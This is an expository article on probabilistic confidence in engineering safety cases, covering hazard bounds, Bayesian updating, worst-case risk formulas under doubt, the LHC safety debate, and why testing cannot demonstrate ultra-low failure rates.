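# Probabilistic models of belief in safety arguments: from hazard bounds and mitigation claims to a degree of confidence

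## What is a safety argument, and what does confidence in one mean?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, railways, nuclear plants, aircraft, cars and medical devices, and a regulator or other assessor often reads the safety case before deciding whether the system may operate. The argument is usually organized by hazard. A hazard is a state or event of the system that can lead to harm, such as a train door opening at speed or gas leaking in a closed room. For each hazard, the author claims that the designers have removed it or made it rare enough to accept, and cites tests, proofs or analyses in support. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe this layout as best practice.

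None of these claims is certain. Tests cover a small part of what software can do, test tools sometimes pass faulty code, and people misread results. An assessor who accepts a safety case does so with some degree of confidence, which researchers have tried to calculate for about thirty years. They treat confidence, which philosophers call "credence", as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim, and they define doubt as 1 minus that number.

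### Why regulators moved from rules to arguments

British workplace safety law used to be mainly prescriptive. The state specified the machine guard or the ventilation, and inspectors checked that it was there. By 1970 this approach had run into problems, and the government appointed a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Some of the rules were obsolete, including 1921 regulations for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that a new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

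The rules also failed to cover most accidents. In 1966, factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. The committee thought the volume of law made matters worse because it led people to see safety as something that outsiders impose. It believed primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

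Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the British safety case to this criticism of prescription. Disasters also contributed to its adoption. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended that every owner or operator of an offshore installation submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator. Regulations of 1992 made this a legal requirement. According to HSE's *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 Post Implementation Review* (2020), operating without an accepted safety case is an offence, and whoever creates the risks must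 show that they are under control.

This change made the assessor's job harder, because deciding whether an argument is good enough takes more judgement than seeing whether a guard is in place. Graydon and Holloway point out that an authority that accepts systems based on "compelling" arguments needs a way to assess how much confidence an argument justifies.

### An example with two hazards

A very small argument is enough to show the parts. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, work with a fragment about a system that has two identified hazards, H1 and H2. It reads as follows in outline form, one of several text layouts that Holloway proposed in *Safety Case Notations* for readers who dislike diagrams:

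- **Conclusion:** all identified hazards are sufficiently mitigated.
  - **Context:** the identified hazards are H1 and H2.
  - **Strategy:** argue over each identified hazard.
    - **Premise 1:** hazard H1 has been eliminated.
    - **Premise 2:** hazard H2 occurs less than once in a million hours.
      - **Justification:** once in a million hours is the limit for H2.

The evidence for the premises is a set of formal verification results (mathematical proofs about the software) and a set of test results. Holloway's own version of the argument uses formal verification for H1. Nešić and colleagues discuss test results as evidence about H2.

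A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument offers some claims, the premises, as grounds for another, the conclusion. Premise 1 is a mitigation claim, which states that the designers have eliminated a hazard or reduced its risk to an accepted level. Premise 2 is a hazard bound, which sets an upper limit on how often the hazard occurs. In a full safety case, the conclusion here would be a premise for a higher claim, and the chain would end in a top claim such as "the system is acceptably safe". Holloway's version has a second branch at that level, about whether the developers built the software with a rigour that matches its hazards.

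The strictness of a hazard bound depends on its units. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one system, but a fleet of a thousand such systems reaches that total in about six weeks. Holloway's version sets the limit for H2 at one in a million per year, which is 8,760 times stricter than one in a million per hour.

An inference rule is the general principle that is supposed to justify believing the conclusion if you believe the premises. Nešić and colleagues state the rule used here, which is that if something is a hazard and is either eliminated or less frequent than its limit, then it is sufficiently mitigated. They call a rule sound if it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Their example of an unsound rule is the step from "senior developers wrote the source code" to "the software implements its safety requirements". It is unsound because senior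 developers also make mistakes, though seniority and code quality go together often enough to make the step tempting.

Even the rule about hazards depends on context, because somebody has to set the limit for H2 and list the hazards. The argument covers only "identified" hazards, so it doesn't rule out a third that nobody thought of. To conclude that the system is safe, an author must add the claim that the list is complete. A claim like this, which states the conditions under which a step of the argument is sound, is called a sideclaim.

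### The same argument as a diagram

Most published safety arguments appear as diagrams, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

In GSN, the example's conclusion about all identified hazards goes in a rectangle at the top, the shape for a claim (which GSN calls a goal). An arrow with a solid head runs down to a parallelogram, the shape for a strategy, with the words "argument over all identified hazards". Two more solid-headed arrows lead from there to two rectangles, for the claims about H1 and H2. Each of these has a solid-headed arrow to a circle, which GSN calls a solution, containing a reference to the evidence. Arrows with hollow heads lead to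 two shapes at the side, a round-ended box for the context that names H1 and H2 and an oval marked J for the justification of the limit. An oval marked A would hold an assumption, a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. The standard's example of an assumption is that all credible hazards have been identified.

Solid arrows stand for support and hollow ones for context. Loops are forbidden, so no claim can end up supporting itself. Whoever draws the diagram is asserting that the two lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. SCSC states that using GSN does not make an argument true, and it leaves readers to decide how strongly they believe the top claim. The core notation has no way to express that belief as a number.

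### How often, and how sure

Suppose an assessor reports 95 per cent confidence that H2 occurs less than once in a million hours. This report contains two probabilities, and much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them.

Once in a million hours is a frequency, a property of the system and its environment that one could in principle measure by running many copies for a very long time and counting occurrences. The 95 per cent is an assessor's degree of belief, given a particular body of evidence. If the designers add a second interlock, the frequency falls. Another year of clean tests on the same design leaves the frequency unchanged but raises the assessor's confidence. Two competent assessors can also differ in confidence about the same system because one has read a report that the other has not.

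The claim about H1 makes the difference even clearer because it contains no frequency. An assessor can be 90 per cent confident that this design has eliminated H1, but the design either has eliminated it or has not, so the 90 per cent cannot be the share of repeated trials in which the design is free of H1.

Nešić and colleagues accordingly define belief in a claim as the probability that the claim is true, given the stated context and the available evidence. *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini, 1995) gives two reasons for using probability rather than only checking that the developers followed good practice. The first is that safety requirements for whole systems are often stated as probabilities, so the requirements for software inside those systems must be too. The second is that knowledge of future failures can only be probabilistic.

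### Changing a belief in the light of evidence

"Given the evidence" has an exact meaning. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that B holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A and B are independent when learning B does not change the probability of A, so that P(A | B) = P(A). The probability that both hold is then P(A) × P(B). Independence makes calculations easy, which is partly why people assume it too readily. The claims about H1 and H2 can depend on each other even if H1 and H2 are physically unconnected, one in the brakes and one in the doors. If the proofs for H1 and the tests for H2 rely on the same requirements document, an assessor who finds an error in that document has reason to lose confidence in both claims.

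Conditional independence is a weaker condition. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning B doesn't change their confidence in A. Nešić and colleagues assume that the premises of a safety argument are conditionally independent given the evidence.

Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability around. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

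P(H) is the prior, the belief before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the belief afterwards. Delic and colleagues give an example from software. In past experience, 3 per cent of modules have a certain type of bug. A test for it raises an alarm on 87 per cent of the modules that have the bug and on 1 per cent of those that do not. If the test raises an alarm on a module, how likely is it that the module has the bug?

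The easiest way to find the answer is to count modules. Out of 10,000 modules, 300 have the bug, and the test catches 261 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 97 of the 9,700 clean modules. That makes 358 alarms, so the probability of a bug given an alarm is 261/358, or about 73 per cent. Many people expect 87 per cent because they confuse this with the probability of an alarm given a bug.

A clean result matters more for a safety case, because that is the evidence a safety case normally presents. The test misses 39 bugs and correctly passes 9,603 modules, so the doubt remaining after a pass is 39/9,642, or 0.4 per cent. Confidence that the module is free of the bug was already 97 per cent before the test, and the clean result raises it to 99.6 per cent.

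The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. If the bug occurred in 0.3 per cent of modules instead of 3 per cent, the same alarm from the same test would leave only a 21 per cent chance that the bug was real. A company may have records to set the prior for a common bug type, but it usually has none for a new system with a rare hazard, so the choice of prior becomes the most contestable step in the calculation. Delic and colleagues say the evaluator must either base the prior on sound evidence or show that other plausible priors would lead to the same conclusion.

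Classical statistics avoids priors. Its "confidence levels" concern how probable the observed evidence would be if some conjecture held, so they are the same kind of probability as the 87 per cent in the example, not the 73. An assessor cannot use them to work out how probable the claim is, given the evidence, without a prior. Here, "statistical confidence" means a classical result of this kind, and "confidence" alone always means degree of belief.

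### Attempts to put a number on it

Delic and colleagues, who were early in the field, complained that assessors combined test results, development records and experience into a verdict by "engineering judgement", a process nobody else could inspect. They quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's gibe that the phrase means people "are just going to make up numbers". They proposed writing the reasoning down as a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities whose arrows show which depend directly on which, with a table of probabilities for each. The partners in the SERENE project then compiled a manual of reusable patterns for such networks. Around 2011 Denney, Pai and Habli built networks that roughly mirror the shape of a safety argument, with the analyst rating each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Others, including Cyra and Górski, used Dempster–Shafer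 theory, a calculus of evidence that distinguishes lack of support for a claim from support for its opposite. By 2016 Graydon and Holloway had collected twelve proposals, five based on Bayesian networks, six on Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives and one on weighted averages. They found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results in practice. In a 2021 paper responding to this review, Nešić and colleagues argued that none of the twelve had defined what it means for a safety claim to be true or for a conclusion to follow from its premises, so it was unclear what the calculated belief was about.

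## How does doubt about a hazard bound change the risk?

An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that hazard H2 occurs less than once in a million hours leaves a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false, without saying how often H2 would then occur. It might be once in 900,000 hours or once a day. For strict limits, most of the risk can come from that 5 per cent chance.

### Probability inside and outside the argument

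Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, distinguish two ways to use probability in a safety case. An assessment is internal when the probability is part of the top claim, as in "the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand". The evidence and lower claims must then be about probabilities too, and each step needs a theory, such as one of statistical testing, to derive the higher claim's probability from what supports it. An assessment is external when the top claim contains no number, as in "the software has no critical faults", and someone outside the argument estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

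They also describe an indirect route, in which a developer follows a standard and regulators accept that as grounds for a figure. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the most demanding level counts as sufficient where the probability of failure must be one in a billion, and a much less demanding level where it must be one in a thousand.

An external assessment can support 99.9 per cent confidence that a system has no critical faults. This is easily confused with the claim that the system works on 99.9 per cent of demands, which the assessment does not support. If there is a fault, the system might fail on every demand or on one in a million, and the confidence figure does not show which.

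A hazard bound held with some confidence involves two kinds of probability, the frequency stated in the claim and the confidence that the claim is true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. They write overall belief in safety as a function of both numbers but do not specify the function. A worst-case version of it has existed since 2007 for systems that act only on demand.

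### The worst case for a protection system

A protection system, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, acts only when called on. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is fixed but unknown. Suppose an expert states only that they have confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no greater than y, and so doubt x. What probability should the expert then give to failure on the next demand?

It is the average of all the values the pfd might have, each weighted by the expert's belief in it. The expert has not supplied those weights, and people find it very hard to do so. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, therefore look for the set of weights that fits the expert's one statement and makes the average as high as possible:

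- Values from 0 up to y have a total weight of 1 − x. The average is highest when all of this weight sits at y.
- Values above y have a total weight of x. The average is highest when all of this weight sits at 1, where the system fails every time.

Adding the two parts gives

P(failure on a random demand) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The derivation holds except for one inequality. Bloomfield and colleagues print a strict "less than", but it should be "at most", because the worst set of weights reaches the bound when the pfd is allowed to equal y.

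This result bears on a habit of reasoning among safety engineers. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the habit arose during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software had to have a probability of failure on demand no higher than 0.0001, and nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that because people were fairly confident of 0.0001, they could conservatively claim 0.001 and treat it as the true value.

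How confident must they be for this to work? Setting x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x equal to 0.001 and solving gives x = 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.0009. The expert therefore needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the stronger claim. Lower levels of confidence fall a long way short:

| Confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001 | Worst-case chance of failure on a random demand |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10009 (about 1 in 10) |
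| 95% | 0.050095 (about 1 in 20) |
| 99% | 0.010099 (about 1 in 99) |
| 99.9% | 0.0010999 (about 1 in 909) |
| 99.91% | 0.0009999 (about 1 in 1,000) |

Claim and doubt play identical roles in the formula, so to meet the target, neither can be larger than it. A better claim cannot make up for doubt, since at 95 per cent confidence even a claim of one failure in a billion demands leaves a worst case of 1 in 20. For a target of 0.00001, the expert would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express this or that anyone would believe them. Giving some probability to the system being perfect, with a pfd of exactly zero, hardly helps, because it moves probability from y to 0 but leaves the probability at 1 unchanged.

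The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since few people who doubt a claimed pfd of 0.0001 think the system might fail every time. Bloomfield and colleagues also consider a milder case, in which belief about the pfd follows a log-normal curve, which is bell-shaped when the pfd is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In one example the most likely pfd is 0.003 and the expert is about 67 per cent confident that it is below 0.01. The average is 0.01, more than three times the most likely value, because the curve has a long upper tail. The worst-case bound for the same 67 per cent would be about 0.34. Doubt raises the risk in both cases, but by much less when the expert can defend a shape for the curve.

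The bound also applies only to a single demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against simply compounding it over many. For the expert with 99.91 per cent confidence in a pfd of 0.0001, treating 0.001 as the true pfd would give a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 demands without a failure. The expert's belief implies a chance of at least about 90 per cent (0.9991 × 0.9999^1000). The figures differ because the claim about the design is either true for every demand or false for every demand. If it is true, the system will probably last, and if it is false, the system may fail at once. Doubt becomes a frequency only across many designs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a regulator who approves ten types of aircraft, with 90 per cent confidence that each is free of critical faults, should expect one of the ten to have them.

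### Why a rate per hour needs a cap

A protection system has a worst case because no probability can exceed 1, but the bound on H2 is a frequency per hour, which has no natural maximum. If an assessor says only "I am 99 per cent confident that H2 occurs less than once in a million hours", the other 1 per cent of belief could be in any higher rate, so the average rate has no upper limit. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues listed extending their method to failure rates as a question for future study.

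To get a finite answer, someone has to argue for a cap, a rate that H2 will not exceed even if the bound turns out to be wrong. With a cap of c, the same reasoning gives

expected rate ≤ (1 − x)y + xc

Suppose the assessor has 99 per cent confidence in once per million hours and can defend a cap of once per ten thousand hours, which is 100 per million. The expected rate can then reach

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 per million hours

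The limit for H2 is 1 occurrence per million hours. The assessor can be 99 per cent sure that the system meets this limit and still expect up to twice the permitted number of occurrences. Over a hundred million hours of fleet operation, there will probably be about 100 occurrences or fewer, but a 1 per cent chance that the design produces as many as 10,000 raises the average to as much as 199. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit's purpose. If it was meant to hold down the number of injuries, the average is the relevant figure.

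In this example the doubt alone contributes 1 per million hours, which is the whole allowance, so even a claim that H2 never occurs would only just meet the limit. The assessor has to reduce the doubt or lower the cap. At 99.9 per cent confidence the doubt contributes a tenth of the allowance, and a claim of 0.9 per million hours would meet the limit.

The effect of tightening a claim depends on the basis for the cap. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that an assessor might be sure a claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they think this is harder to defend than the worst case. A cap set this way moves with the claim, so tightening the claim on H2 to 0.5 per million hours lowers the cap to 50 per million. The expected rate is then 0.995 per million hours, which meets the limit. If the cap instead comes from a separate feature of the system, such as a mechanical lock that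 works whatever the software does, a stronger claim about the software does not change it. An assessor who lowers the cap along with the claim without explaining why has assumed part of the reduction in risk that they needed to show.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the capped formula to the claim that a new type of aircraft fails catastrophically on at most one flight in a billion. With 99 per cent confidence in the claim and a cap of one in a thousand, the worst-case chance of an accident on the next flight is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Proving a lower figure with the same confidence would make no practical difference to this worst-case chance. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion. They multiply the doubt by the chance that a faulty system fails, and find no credible pair of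 values that gives a chance of failure of one in a billion per hour.

A chain of fallback claims can lower the bound on the expected rate. Suppose that, if the bound on H2 is wrong, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 10 per million hours, and otherwise relies on the cap of 100. The expected rate is then at most 0.99 + 0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100), or 1.18 per million hours instead of 1.99. Each fallback needs its own support, from testing, operating experience or a separate layer of protection.

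### When the argument may be mistaken

Both formulas are cases of something more general. Let "ok" mean that the argument for a risk estimate is correct, and let R be the risk, whether as a chance per demand, a rate per hour or the probability of a catastrophe. Then

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

R(ok) is the figure the argument supports, and R(not ok) is the risk if the argument contains a mistake. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so any dispute has to be about the values put into it.

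An argument can contain a mistake and still reach a true conclusion. For example, a proof that the train doors are safe can contain an error even though the doors are safe. The chance that an argument contains a mistake is therefore usually higher than the chance that its conclusion is false, and the risk given a mistake is lower than the risk given a false conclusion. An assessor who multiplies the chance of a mistake by the risk given a false conclusion will overstate the risk.

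Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, brought the formula to bear on catastrophes that could kill a billion people or more. All three were then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives the probability *if its argument is sound*, since no argument can fully allow for its own errors. Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose too that the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again one in a thousand. The formula gives

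0.999 × one in a billion + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ one in a million

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost none of it comes from the report's calculation. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10 per cent barely changes it, and an extra one in a million chance of a house fire is too small to justify a second report. The possibility of error also doesn't always raise the estimate. If the reported probability of a disaster is 99.9 per cent, doubt about the reasoning should lower it. In Ord and colleagues' analysis, doubt raises the estimate because they consider only reports of extremely small risks, where almost any alternative value is higher.

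"Probing the Improbable" judges how likely an argument is to be flawed by splitting it into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

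### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues start from the retraction rate of published papers, which they treat as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws because a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing. They cite a 2007 analysis by Cokol and colleagues, who found a raw rate of 6.3 retractions per 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

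The raw retraction rate has since risen about tenfold. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers indexed in PubMed from 1999 to 2022, or 6 per 10,000. But this doesn't show that honest mistakes have become ten times as common. Ord and colleagues relied on a finding that 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors, whereas *Research integrity within systematic reviews* cites studies that attribute about two thirds to misconduct, and describes the present share as almost certainly higher. A retraction rate therefore includes many cases of fraud, which is a different problem from a subtle flaw in a careful safety argument, and it leaves out flaws that nobody has found.

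Searching papers directly for errors gives far higher numbers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an automated checker built on the language model GPT-5 searched 2,500 machine-learning papers for objective mistakes and found an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts confirmed 83.2 per cent of a sample of 316 reported mistakes. Most papers therefore contain some mistake, but P(ok) is about a paper's conclusion, which a mistake need not overturn. These counts also depend on the checker. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three other models reported "clear errors" in most of the articles they read from eight journals, and the number varied much more between models than between journals.

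Error rates for simple arithmetic may be more relevant to a long calculation. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, although lives were at stake. They assume that risk analysts are more careful and have more time, so they suggest a one in a thousand chance of an error per simple calculation.

None of these figures applies directly to a particular safety argument, which may have had many more readers than an ordinary paper. But they make it hard to defend a chance of error as low as one in a million for a single argument, and risk estimates of one in a billion require a chance of error close to that.

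### The Large Hadron Collider

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The collider was about to start up in 2008, and critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, had prompted similar fears that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

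The argument for safety in both cases was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. An influential analysis for the Brookhaven machine used this to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

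In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and arrived at a risk from accelerators of less than one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues present this as proof that expert safety arguments can contain important errors. The argument's conclusion also held despite the mistake, which is a reason not to set R(not ok) too high.

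Giddings and Mangano wrote a safety analysis for the new collider with three layers. They argued first that, according to several theories, any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate could be dangerous when made at the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which is unlikely for a stable black hole. Third, a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Ord and colleagues praise this design because it reduces the chance that the whole argument fails.

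Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. With R(ok) that small, the first half of the formula is negligible, and the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues calculate how small that risk would have to be to be acceptable, rather than estimating it. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of a flaw in the argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contains a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below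 0.15 per cent. They call it overly bold to assume a value this low without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the last word.

This conclusion depends on how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. Even if the report is wrong, the collider would have to produce a black hole, which would have to persist, stay inside the Earth and grow fast enough to matter. Someone who thinks these conditions independently unlikely can accept the calculation and still put the chance of disaster far below 0.15 per cent. But that judgement needs its own support, which should not rely on the physics just assumed to be wrong.

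### Can anyone know the risk after a mistake?

Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A critic can object that the formula then multiplies a rough guess by an unknown, so the product is useless.

The critic is right that the formula cannot produce a trustworthy number from such inputs, but that does not justify going back to the number in the report. Using R(ok) as the overall risk is equivalent to assuming that R(not ok) is equally low, or that mistakes never happen. Either assumption puts a value on the unknown without defending it.

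A better response is to calculate how high the rate could be if the argument is mistaken without the overall rate exceeding its limit, and then judge whether the real rate could be higher than that, as Ord and colleagues do for the collider. For H2, suppose the argument supports a rate of 0.5 per million hours and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that it is correct. For the overall rate to stay within 1 per million, the rate given a mistake must be at most (1 − 0.99 × 0.5)/0.01, or 50.5 per million hours. That is about once in 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of continuous running. Engineers who know the doors, the locks and the record of earlier models can sensibly debate whether even a badly mistaken analysis could miss a hazard that frequent, without knowing the exact rate.

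*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with those before the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, defends rough estimates on different grounds. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, imprecise and contested expert judgements are all they have. This is a good reason to use such judgements, but not to trust any particular one.

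A more serious difficulty is that this reasoning might rule out every action, since no one can prove beyond all possibility of error that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. This answer helps less when someone has proposed a mechanism but there is almost no evidence for it, and mechanisms are easy to invent. In those cases we need a reason to think the danger is real before the method can justify caution, and the possibility of error in the reassuring argument is not such a reason.

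Disagreement about R(not ok) can also be permanent. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts asteroid impacts with catastrophes that have never happened. The long record of years with and without impacts eventually outweighs whatever people first believed about asteroids, but for an unprecedented catastrophe there may be no data that would bring two reasonable people to agree. The collider is close to the unprecedented case, while a train door is much closer to the asteroid case because a company can observe thousands of doors for years and learn how badly its analyses go wrong.

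Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be mistaken, and apply the formula to that possibility. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that safety reports should be taken at face value, the estimate in the earlier example becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. This is still a hundred times the report's figure, so even a reader who doubts the method has reason to distrust a very small number that rests on a single argument.

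As part of the remedy in engineering, Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators collect data on how often carefully argued safety claims have failed and by how much, which would give both unknowns in the formula some basis in fact. They believe such claims have usually not been very dangerously wrong, though they mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as exceptions. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets a test for doubts that a safety case's writers already know about. The likelihood of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst consequences of doing so, must fall below an agreed threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby usually make this judgement in words, such as "minor" and "negligible", and they count the minor doubts, since ten might be tolerable where a hundred would not.

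## How can testing and operation justify confidence in a hazard bound?

The most direct evidence for a hazard bound is a long record in which the hazard never occurred. Suppose a company has run train doors of one design for T hours in total and has never seen H2. How confident can an assessor be that H2 occurs less than once per million hours?

### What an event-free record shows

If H2 occurs at a constant rate of λ per hour and occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A design in which H2 occurs once per million hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of running its first million hours without it, so such a run is weak evidence of a lower rate.

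Turning this into confidence takes a prior. The simplest is flat, which treats every rate as equally credible before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−λT) and rescales the result so that the total belief is 1. The share of belief that ends up below a limit L is

confidence that λ is below L = 1 − e^(−LT)

| Limit | Event-free hours for 95% confidence | Event-free hours for 99% confidence |
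|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Once in a million hours | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| Once in a billion hours | 3.0 billion (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion (about 525,000 years) |

A hazard-free record only as long as the limit, such as a million hours for H2, gives 63 per cent confidence. Reaching 95 per cent for H2 takes 3.0 million hours if it does not occur during the test, or 4.7 million if it occurs once.

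Testing many copies at once takes less time. A thousand doors running continuously accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days, but if those doors are on passenger trains, someone has decided to use them before having the evidence. Testing against Holloway's stricter limit for H2, one in a million per year, would take the same thousand doors about 3,000 years.

For a protection system, the assessor counts demands instead of hours. Bishop and colleagues (2011) give the standard figure of 4,602 failure-free demands for 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001. This figure comes from a flat prior over pfds from 0 to 1. The classical calculation gives almost the same number, which may be why people often quote it without mentioning a prior. Testing on this scale is practical. After the Sizewell B reactor was licensed, engineers tested its shutdown software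 on many realistic demands, and the results supported a pfd bound of 0.001 with high confidence.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limits are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours as reasonable in itself. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

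One objection to a very low hazard bound is that testing cannot show that a system meets it. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further t hours without failure. After a thousand failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next thousand. An assessor who wants an even chance that the system will last another billion hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

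Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure. Testing ten copies, about the most that budgets allow, would take 114,000 years. Even 10,000 copies would take 114 years, and one failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

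Butler and Finelli then consider whether engineers could save time by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. In one, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the trend reached the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The corresponding times for the other five range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each repair brings less improvement. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the total time on test grew almost twelvefold.

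Testing faster than real time helps only when a system's inputs arrive more slowly than they can be tested. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second, like a flight controller, still needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years, and one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. A reactor shutdown system, which may wait years for a real demand, is therefore a much better candidate for statistical testing than the software that flies an aircraft.

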